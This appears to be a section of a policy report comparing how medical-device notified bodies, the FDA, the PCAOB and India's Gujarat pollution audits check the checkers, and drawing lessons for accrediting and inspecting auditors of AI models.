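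It isn't clear how much of the delay comes from a shortage of examiners. Only 14 of the 52 bodies reported that more than half the applications they received were complete. A lack of resources made up about 6% of the reasons bodies gave for refusing applications, compared with 30% for applications outside the body's field of designation and 25% for incomplete ones. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which covers an earlier round of the survey, reports that the manufacturer accounts for 58% of the certification time and the notified body for 42%. All these figures come from the notified bodies, which have a reason not to blame themselves. Even by their figures, the notified body accounts for five to eight months of a certification that takes 13 to 18.

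Lawmakers delayed the start of the regulation by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules were then due to expire by May 2024. In 2023, with thousands of devices still waiting, the EU extended them to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 in the four months around that date, the largest rise in the Austrian institute's series. The extension has kept many old certificates in force for years, although the regulation was meant to retire weak ones.

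Some manufacturers have dropped products instead of recertifying them. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies had reduced their range to cope with the new rules. The figure does not show whether these cuts removed bad devices or deprived hospitals of useful ones with small sales.

European reforms now aim for lighter and faster procedures. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, among other changes, to drop the five-year limit on certificates, which forces every manufacturer to queue again for review. A separate measure, Regulation 2026/977, sets maximum times for each stage of a notified body's review, according to I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a page by a consultancy that sells certification help. Deadlines make waiting times more predictable, but they don't add reviewers, and an understaffed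 body can meet them by examining less.

Before it had enough qualified examiners, the EU raised the standard for accreditation and required every certificate to be renewed, and it then had to relax the law. An AI law that required every flagged model to pass review by a licensed evaluator would run the same risk. In AI, though, a delay of 13 to 18 months would outlast the useful life of many models.

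### FDA staff and industry fees

The FDA has two main routes to market for medical devices. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials. Most moderate-risk devices go through a lighter procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. In the year to September 2025, the agency received 4,151 applications under 510(k) and 581 original or supplementary applications for premarket approval.

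Manufacturers have helped pay for the FDA's reviews of medical devices since a 2002 law, which Congress has renewed about every five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA Medical Device User Fee Program* (2016), the fees are so important to the FDA's budget that Congress regards each renewal as "must pass" legislation. Companies pay when they register a factory and when they submit a device, and taxpayers cover the rest.

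In the United States, as in Europe, the money comes partly from the companies under review. But a US manufacturer cannot take its fee to another examiner. It pays the agency under a fee schedule set in advance, and no reviewer gains or loses a client because of a decision.

Industry influences the programme as a whole, because the FDA negotiates each renewal with industry representatives. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a summary of the latest draft, describes more than a year of public input, talks with industry and parallel consultation with patients and health professionals. Companies mainly get faster decisions. The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* commits the agency to decide 90% of original premarket approval applications within 180 days of its own review time, or 320 days if it consults an outside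 committee. The average 510(k) should take 128 calendar days in 2028 and 112 by 2032, including the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The draft also states that nothing in it prevents the FDA from protecting public health.

A reviewer with a deadline and an incomplete file could still feel pressure to clear the device, but a refusal counts toward the targets as much as an approval. The fees have also helped the agency to hire. The agreement now in force set annual hiring targets, with penalties for missing them, which the draft replaces with public reporting on recruitment. The FDA had met or was on track to meet 46 of its 48 performance goals for 2023 to 2025. The FDA's 2025 performance report shows that it missed the 2024 goal for the total time taken by 510(k) applications.

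This arrangement could suit an AI testing agency whose budget is too small. Stein and colleagues recommended funding AI institutes through a mix of public money and industry fees. The FDA doesn't depend much on any single company for its income, because about 30,000 device factories are registered with it and more than half of the companies that file 510(k) applications are small businesses. An AI agency might, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. If they supplied much of the agency's budget, each would have far more influence in the negotiation held every five years.

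Public reviewers do not guarantee a demanding test either. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on the monitoring of high-risk devices, reports that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, wanted to abolish the 510(k) procedure because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. Kramer and colleagues cite a finding by Congress's auditors that the FDA cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, although this highest class was supposed to face a stricter route. Even on the stricter route, only 27% of 123 studies behind approvals of heart and blood-vessel devices were randomised, and 14% were blinded.

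### Comparing the results

Europe is faster for high-risk devices. In one analysis covered by Kramer and colleagues' review, 46 devices that went through premarket approval had reached the European market about three years earlier on average. For 510(k) devices the gap was only about four months, and it had shrunk to 18 days by 2010. The data came from a convenience sample of 12 companies, and Kramer and colleagues considered the study open to bias in industry's favour. But an independent study of 42 FDA applications had a similar result. The EU had approved five of the seven devices that the FDA rejected, and the FDA's reasons included flawed trial designs and missing clinical data.

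Researchers have to follow devices after approval to learn whether those five were good products that American patients missed or poor ones that European patients received. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) did this in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* for 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, searching public databases up to January 2016 for safety alerts and recalls.

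Of the 309 devices, 206 were approved in both Europe and the United States. Europe approved 129 of these first, and the United States approved 77 first. The other 103 were approved only in Europe. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first or alone, 62 (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first. The researchers adjusted for time, type of treatment, regulatory pathway and company size, and separated the devices that never reached the American market. After adjustment, a device approved first in Europe was 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time as one approved first in the United States. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be modest or very large.

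The study is observational, and its adjustment does not rule out some other explanations. Companies may take their least proven devices to Europe first because the requirements are lower, in which case part of the difference reflects what manufacturers chose to submit. An alert is only a rough sign of harm, since it can concern a few units or millions, and a country that monitors devices more closely will find more problems. The sample is mostly cardiovascular devices (245 of the 309, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform*). All of it predates the stricter designation rules, so the study cannot show whether they have helped.

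Another study in Kramer and colleagues' review estimated about 105 high-risk recalls in the EU between 2005 and 2009, close to the American number. Because Europe approved more devices, its rate of recalls per device was probably no higher. That seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, but the earlier study counted recalls across all kinds of device, while Hwang and colleagues followed a defined group of novel devices and adjusted for differences between them. Their finding deserves more weight for products that resemble a new AI model, because those are also new and complicated and have little history of use.

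Clinicians in Europe tend to wait for the American trial results before recommending a device, one of the researchers told TCTMD in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, citing work by other economists. If so, getting a European certificate early was worth less to manufacturers than it appears, and Europe relied partly on evidence that the FDA had demanded. Such evidence was often hard to find from other sources. Hwang and colleagues found published results for the main trials of only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations.

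The larger problem with drawing lessons about examiners is that Europe's private reviewers also applied a less demanding legal test. A notified body had to be satisfied that a device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks, often on limited testing, whereas the FDA wanted clinical evidence of effectiveness for the riskiest products. A government agency applying the European test might have let through many of the same devices, so the comparison is stronger evidence for a strict test than for public reviewers.

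### Private reviewers inside the FDA

The United States has also tried private examiners, who apply the same legal test as the agency's own reviewers. Under a 1997 law, the FDA has accredited outside firms to do the first review of certain low- and moderate-risk 510(k) applications. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm, and owes the agency no application fee. The firm checks the file, asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps, and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. FDA staff then review it and make the final decision, by law within 30 days. If something is missing, they put the file on hold and send questions back through the firm.

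The programme is still very small after almost 30 years. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, with data to March 2026, lists nine accredited firms. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the FDA accepted 67 applications from them, about 1.6% of all 510(k)s. Two firms, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, supplied 65 of the 67. None of the other seven completed five or more applications in any reported year.

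The results of the applications that have reached a final decision are unusually easy to check, because the FDA publishes the firms' advice next to its own verdict:

| Fiscal year | Files decided | Firm advised clearance | FDA cleared | FDA refused | Withdrawn, deleted or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 77 | 64 | 4 | 9 |
| 2024 | 67 | 67 | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| 2025 | 61 | 61 | 51 | 4 | 6 |
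| 2026 (to March) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The firms recommended clearance all 233 times. This doesn't prove they were lenient, because a firm can work with the manufacturer until the file is good enough to recommend, and a hopeless application may never reach the FDA. But the FDA can learn almost nothing about which files are weak from a firm's recommendation alone. The agency refused nine of the devices, and another 21 applications ended without a decision on the merits. Without the FDA's own review, at least those nine would presumably have gone on sale.

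The FDA's second look has often come close to repeating the whole review. During talks on the fee agreement in 2016, the agency presented a survey in which staff who had assessed these files reported major issues in 80% of them, such as a missing comparison with the older device or no argument for why the two were equivalent, according to RAPS. Use of the programme had fallen sharply. The agency promised to train the firms, audit them, publish their performance and remove incompetent ones so that it could end routine repeat reviews (FDAnews, *New Details Emerge on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments*). Two years later, it expected that within three years almost all files from certified firms would need no substantial repeat review, according to Citeline's *Third-Party Review*.

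The quarterly figures give only a rough idea of how thoroughly FDA staff now review each file. In 2025 the agency asked for more information 19 times on 61 files. It took 41 days on average, above the 30-day limit, and decided 71% of files within the limit. The average fell to 17 days in the first half of 2026, but 15 of that period's 43 files were still undecided, and slow cases will raise the average.

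Manufacturers have little reason to use the programme while the FDA repeats so much of the private firms' work. The average application through the programme in 2025 took 141 days from the day the firm received the file to a decision. The target for ordinary 510(k) applications in 2028 is 128 days. A small company also pays the FDA a reduced fee, so hiring a private firm may save it nothing.

For AI, the FDA's programme is a useful test of accredited private evaluation in which the government makes the final decision. Checking every file protects strongly against lenient firms, and publishing how the firms' advice compares with the outcomes provides a form of oversight that European patients have never had. But checking every file also removes most of the labour saving that justified using private firms. Repeating only a random sample of reviews in depth might keep much of the deterrent with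 less work, provided a firm that failed the repeat could lose its accreditation. The FDA has not tried this on a large enough scale to judge, because too few manufacturers take part.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, which it takes from product law, for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act divides these systems into two groups, the first of which covers AI that is a product already subject to EU rules, or a safety component of one, and that needs outside certification under those rules. Software that reads medical scans is an example. The notified body that certifies the device also checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, so the bodies with the longest queues take on extra work that requires new skills.

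The second group is a list of sensitive uses, including biometric identification, hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. For most of these, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside review. The provider of a biometric system can do this only if it has fully followed the official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body of its choice. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. This fits the view of Stein and colleagues that public bodies should handle the most sensitive reviews.

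Notified bodies do not review general-purpose models, including those above the threshold of 10^25 operations. If a hospital's diagnostic tool runs on such a model, a notified body would examine how the tool performs for patients, but not whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises these models, and its AI Office can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the models.

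## Financial auditors and the body that inspects them

Companies listed on an American stock exchange must have a private accounting firm check their accounts every year. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, much as a device maker hires a notified body. Since 2003, a separate organisation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors' files and published much of what it found. Supporters of private auditing for AI often cite the PCAOB as the way to keep auditors honest.

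### What an audit opinion asserts

Investors who cannot see a company's books have to rely on the accounts its managers write. When Congress drafted the first federal securities laws after the crash of 1929, it could have had government staff check those accounts. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued that private firms should do it. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress gave the work to private firms, and for almost 70 years the profession mostly policed itself.

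An audit ends in a short signed opinion. In the usual, favourable opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position under the accounting rules. A misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor tests samples of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and claims only "reasonable assurance", which is high but short of certainty. The opinion doesn't cover whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying. At larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, such as the rules on who may approve a payment.

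### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken on some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief.

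Senior Andersen partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew about the finance chief's conflict of interest but decided to keep the client, whose fees could reach $100 million a year, according to a memo of the meeting. Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's technical standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the firm took him off Enron matters after the client complained. Enron corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

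Nobody can show that the consulting money caused the bad audits, since a $25 million audit fee alone gave the auditor reason to keep the client happy. Congress still treated the extra business as a large part of the problem when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Auditors may no longer sell audit clients services such as bookkeeping, financial system design or internal audit, although tax advice remains legal. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over after five years. The board's audit committee, whose members are independent of management, now chooses the auditor, sets its fee and approves any other work in advance.

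The Act also created the PCAOB. A firm must register with it before auditing a listed company, so registration works as a licence. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, and it inspects and disciplines registered firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

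A levy on listed companies and securities brokers pays for this work. The SEC must approve the levy and the budget each year, as it did in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. CAISI's annual budget would fund the PCAOB for about ten days. The inspected audit firms contribute very little, so the PCAOB depends on them for money less than the FDA depends on the device makers whose fees it collects. The Act also lets the PCAOB match private-sector salaries, as a board member stressed in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

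These reforms left the main conflict of interest in place, because the client still pays. An audit committee is a better customer than a finance chief with something to hide, but its members also want a smooth audit at a reasonable price. An auditor who qualifies an opinion risks losing years of fees. Rotation rules apply to partners, not firms, so a firm can keep a client for decades. The PCAOB raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

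### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's most serious public finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", named after the part of the report that lists it. It means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the results for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. They show the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

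| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the 2025 share of brokerage firm audits with faults was 66%.

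Inspectors choose most files because they expect problems in them, so none of these percentages is an error rate for audits in general. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that 48 of the 64 audits it reviewed at Deloitte were chosen for risk, 12 at random and four for special topics. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based group. The random group had no such deficiency in 2024 either, but the two years together cover only 24 files. If those were a true random sample, Deloitte's real deficiency rate could still be as high as about 12%.

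The inspectors also read only part of each file, so a clean result doesn't show that the whole audit was sound. Nor does a deficiency mean the accounts were wrong. At one Deloitte client, a consumer goods company, the auditors had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of its revenue, and one of their samples was too small. The prices may still have been accurate. The PCAOB often cannot find out, because it has no direct access to the company's managers or books and sees only the auditor's records and the company's public filings. This makes an inspection weaker than a backcheck, in which someone would repeat part of the audit to see whether its conclusion was true.

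Investors learn even less about individual clients and firms. The published report calls the consumer goods company "Issuer A". By law, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm addresses them in that time.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates odds of about 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8% in one year. It also describes the timing of the reports as odd. In 2025 the PCAOB dated all four on the same day in February, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. A firm may confidentially challenge a draft finding before the board and then ask the SEC to review it. The article suggests that the board may have removed findings its staff had proposed,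 but acknowledges that this is speculation.

Those odds are weaker grounds for suspicion than they seem, because they rule out luck but don't distinguish between better audits, softer inspectors and a different choice of files. The article's trend also starts in 2022, when the rate peaked at 26%. Thomson Reuters gives 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021, so 8% is a record low for recent years, but the drop from 2020 is much smaller than the drop from 2022. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. An audit committee could settle part of the question by asking its own auditor for the draft report, which the firm is free to share.

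### Whether inspection improves audits

Falling deficiency rates cannot show that inspection works, because the inspectors produce the rates themselves. Phillip Lamoreaux used a better test in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States and hire auditors at home. Those auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's and for years several in Europe, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors with auditors in countries that did not.

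Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often than other auditors that a client might not survive the coming year, and they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences between the two groups in the period before inspections began. Governments, not auditors, decided whether inspectors had access, so good auditors could not simply choose to be in the inspected group.

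His measures are indirect. More warnings are an improvement only if the warned companies deserved them, and a government that admits foreign inspectors may also be tightening its own rules. Still, the prospect of inspection appears to have made all these auditors stricter, even though the companies they audited paid their fees. Later events in China fit this. Beijing admitted PCAOB inspectors in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. In their first reports, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong.

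### Four firms and the Wirecard failure

Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms, which together audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. A multinational needs an auditor with offices and specialists almost everywhere, and it may have to rule out a firm that already sells it consulting, so it can be left with only one or two choices. The PCAOB's register overstates the supply of auditors, because 863 of the 1,444 registered firms perform none of the audits the PCAOB oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

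Concentration in the audit market makes firms hard to punish. If a regulator struck off one of the four, thousands of companies would need a new auditor, with only three firms left to share them. Wirecard, a German payments company in the country's leading share index, is an example. EY approved its accounts for years. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

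Asking a bank to confirm a balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. TÜV Rheinland similarly did not look at PIP's invoices. KPMG did the first, partial backcheck after Wirecard's supervisory board hired it following press reports of fraud. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's business.

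Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY kept its existing clients. The penalty hurt EY but fell far short of withdrawing its licence. The regulator had little room to go further because so few firms can do the work.

### Pressure on the inspector

The PCAOB has come under heavy political pressure since 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Jim Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board's 2026 budget is 9% smaller, at $362.1 million, and cuts members' pay by roughly half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders'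 Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Staff numbers are due to fall by 47 to 817.

In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member welcomed a smaller budget, arguing that if rising deficiency rates once justified more money, falling rates should justify less. But the rates may have fallen because of the inspections, in which case the drop would not be a good reason to cut the budget.

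In June, Logothetis also said that the PCAOB draws conclusions about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample of audits. He wants inspectors to examine the firm's quality-control system first and use individual files to confirm how that system works. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes him as saying that quality comes from "systems, not by isolated engagements". He is right about the sample, but writing good procedures is easier than following them, and inspectors catch the difference in the individual files.

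The new approach depends on a quality-control standard called QC 1000, which the PCAOB has just loosened. The original version required firms with more than 100 listed clients to have at least one independent person evaluate the firm's judgements about its own controls. The PCAOB dropped that requirement after objections from auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November 2026, effective 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). So inspectors will rely more on the firms' own systems, even though the standard no longer requires that independent evaluation.

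The PCAOB, unlike CAISI, has a legal duty to publish its inspection reports, but that duty does not protect its board members from dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to dismiss them, so an administration that controls the SEC can replace them at will. If the PCAOB softened its findings, the published reports would give little sign of it.

### A PCAOB for AI auditors

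The PCAOB created a Super Intelligence Unit in its enforcement division in November 2026, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). Its legal remit covers audits of companies' accounts, not of AI models. Brundage and colleagues propose a new non-profit organisation to do for AI auditors what the PCAOB does for accountants. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them, refer them for prosecution or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the organisation would pay more than government salaries, and Brundage and colleagues hope it would move as fast as the private sector.

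Brundage and colleagues also try to guard against the pressure that the PCAOB has met. Several governments would appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could take control. Funding would come from diverse sources, and a significant part of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make the body harder to capture but also harder to create, since governments that disagree about AI regulation would have to share it. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

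A separate accreditation programme would certify individual auditors. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for fields such as biosecurity, information security or the testing of dangerous capabilities. Organisations would earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality controls. Specialists without certificates could still do limited technical work on an audit, and university researchers could train as part-time auditors. The number of accreditations would be a poor measure of capacity, because far more firms can be accredited than do audits, as the PCAOB's register shows.

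Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They want fees that never depend on an audit's result and a strict separation between auditing and consulting, but they doubt this is enough while the client still awards the next contract. Rules elsewhere often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialised auditor could hardly stay below that limit. Payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator or an industry levy might avoid the problem, but Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Accounting offers no model for them, since its levy pays the inspector and has never paid the auditors.

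### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Financial auditors work from profession-wide rules. Accounting rules specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue, and auditing standards specify what evidence the auditor needs. PCAOB inspectors could therefore fault Deloitte for a missing test and cite the exact paragraph it had breached. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no accepted, detailed criteria of this kind. If an evaluator failed to try a certain attack on a model's safeguards, an inspector could call the omission unwise but could not cite a broken rule. Accreditation can test whether an evaluator knows the standards, but that is of limited use until AI has them.

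Standards alone don't guarantee good audits. Enron could keep a partnership off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital. This precise rule encouraged schemes that met it on paper, and at least one that didn't meet it at all. Accounting also requires judgement, such as estimating how much a bank will lose on its loans. At BDO and Grant Thornton, testing estimates was among the most common sources of serious deficiencies in 2025.

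Accountants also benefit from repetition. A retailer records millions of sales in much the same way, so auditors can check a modest sample and learn a good deal about the rest. A bank or customer usually holds a matching record. Tests of a model's safeguards don't generalise in this way. Even if a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a weapon, the next one may succeed, because an attacker will keep searching for wording that works. Evaluators also have no outside record of what the model can do to check their results against.

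Compliance reviews are much closer to accounting than capability tests are. If a developer's safety framework requires certain tests before each release, an auditor can check each release for dated results. A cloud provider can confirm how much training compute a developer used, as a bank confirms a client's balance to an auditor. Inspectors could start checking this kind of audit fairly soon, but inspection of capability tests and of judgements about whether a framework is good enough would have to wait for better standards.

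Timing is also a problem. The inspection reports of August 2026 cover audits of 2024 accounts. Accounts change slowly enough that a finding is still useful almost two years later, but an AI developer will have replaced its model by then, perhaps several times. An inspector of AI auditors would have to work during the audit or within weeks of it.

If an AI developer keeps a copy of the model that an auditor tested, an inspector can rerun the tests and compare the results, which the PCAOB cannot do with a client's books. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of repeat audit, by a separate auditor with the same access, as one way to inspect. It would cost more than reading files, and it would require a right of access to the developer's systems. The PCAOB has never had such a right at the companies whose auditors it inspects.

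## The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment: changing who pays the auditor

After Enron, Congress gave American auditors an inspector but let their clients go on choosing and paying them. Economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat later tried the change that Congress had avoided. They randomly chose half of a group of factories and took away their power to pick and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. Because the factories were chosen at random, the result is much better evidence about the effects of companies paying their own auditors than a comparison between countries or industries.

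### Strict rules and cheap reports

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants in a state that had three of India's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that the Board's own inspections were failing and introduced private audits, the first scheme of its kind in India. Every year, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an environmental audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent its report to the plant and the Board.

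The rules looked strict. The Board accredited each four-person team and reviewed the accreditation every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Gujarat therefore already required plants to rotate audit firms, a rule the PCAOB considered and dropped. The Board could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports and close a plant that filed no report.

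Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some measurements. The Board did little with reports it didn't trust. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the Board ignored the reports, but the court refused.

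### Four changes at once

The researchers began with 2,771 small and medium plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and provisionally picked 633 that seemed to need an audit. They randomly assigned half of these to the reform, then looked more closely at what each plant made and discharged, and dropped those that needed no audit. That left 473 plants, mostly textile factories, with 233 in the reform and 240 outside it. Dropping plants after random assignment could have biased the comparison, but the same criteria applied to both groups, which were similar on nearly everything the researchers measured.

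In the reform group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, enough to cover full sampling and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same outlets. The colleges audited only the dirtiest class of plant, which was not part of the study, so they never competed with the firms they were checking.

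In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A perfect match scored zero, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, the score detects consistent bias better than carelessness. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

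### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants outside the reform, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The difference is clearest for dust in boiler smoke. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Outside the reform | In the reform |
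|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Among plants outside the reform, auditors reported only 7% over the dust limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just inside the limit, because it attracts little attention. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

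The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors still skewed their figures. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants in both groups, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a reform plant, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors moving into the reform group. A law that relies mainly on accreditation may therefore not secure honest reports, because a regulator cannot identify honest firms in advance if a firm's honesty depends on who hires it.

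About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at reform plants than at plants outside the reform. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants outside the reform account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

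The Board's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's power, in over 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so only the worst polluters cleaned up. A truthful evaluation of an AI model would also have little effect on a developer if nobody could act on it, and neither the British institute nor CAISI has the power to do so.

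The researchers estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they regard both figures as far from definitive.

### What the bundle hides

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some could succeed alone. A plant that still chose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if the fee came from a common pool. An auditor who was paid more but faced no risk of a backcheck could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. An auditor assigned by the regulator but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the samples.

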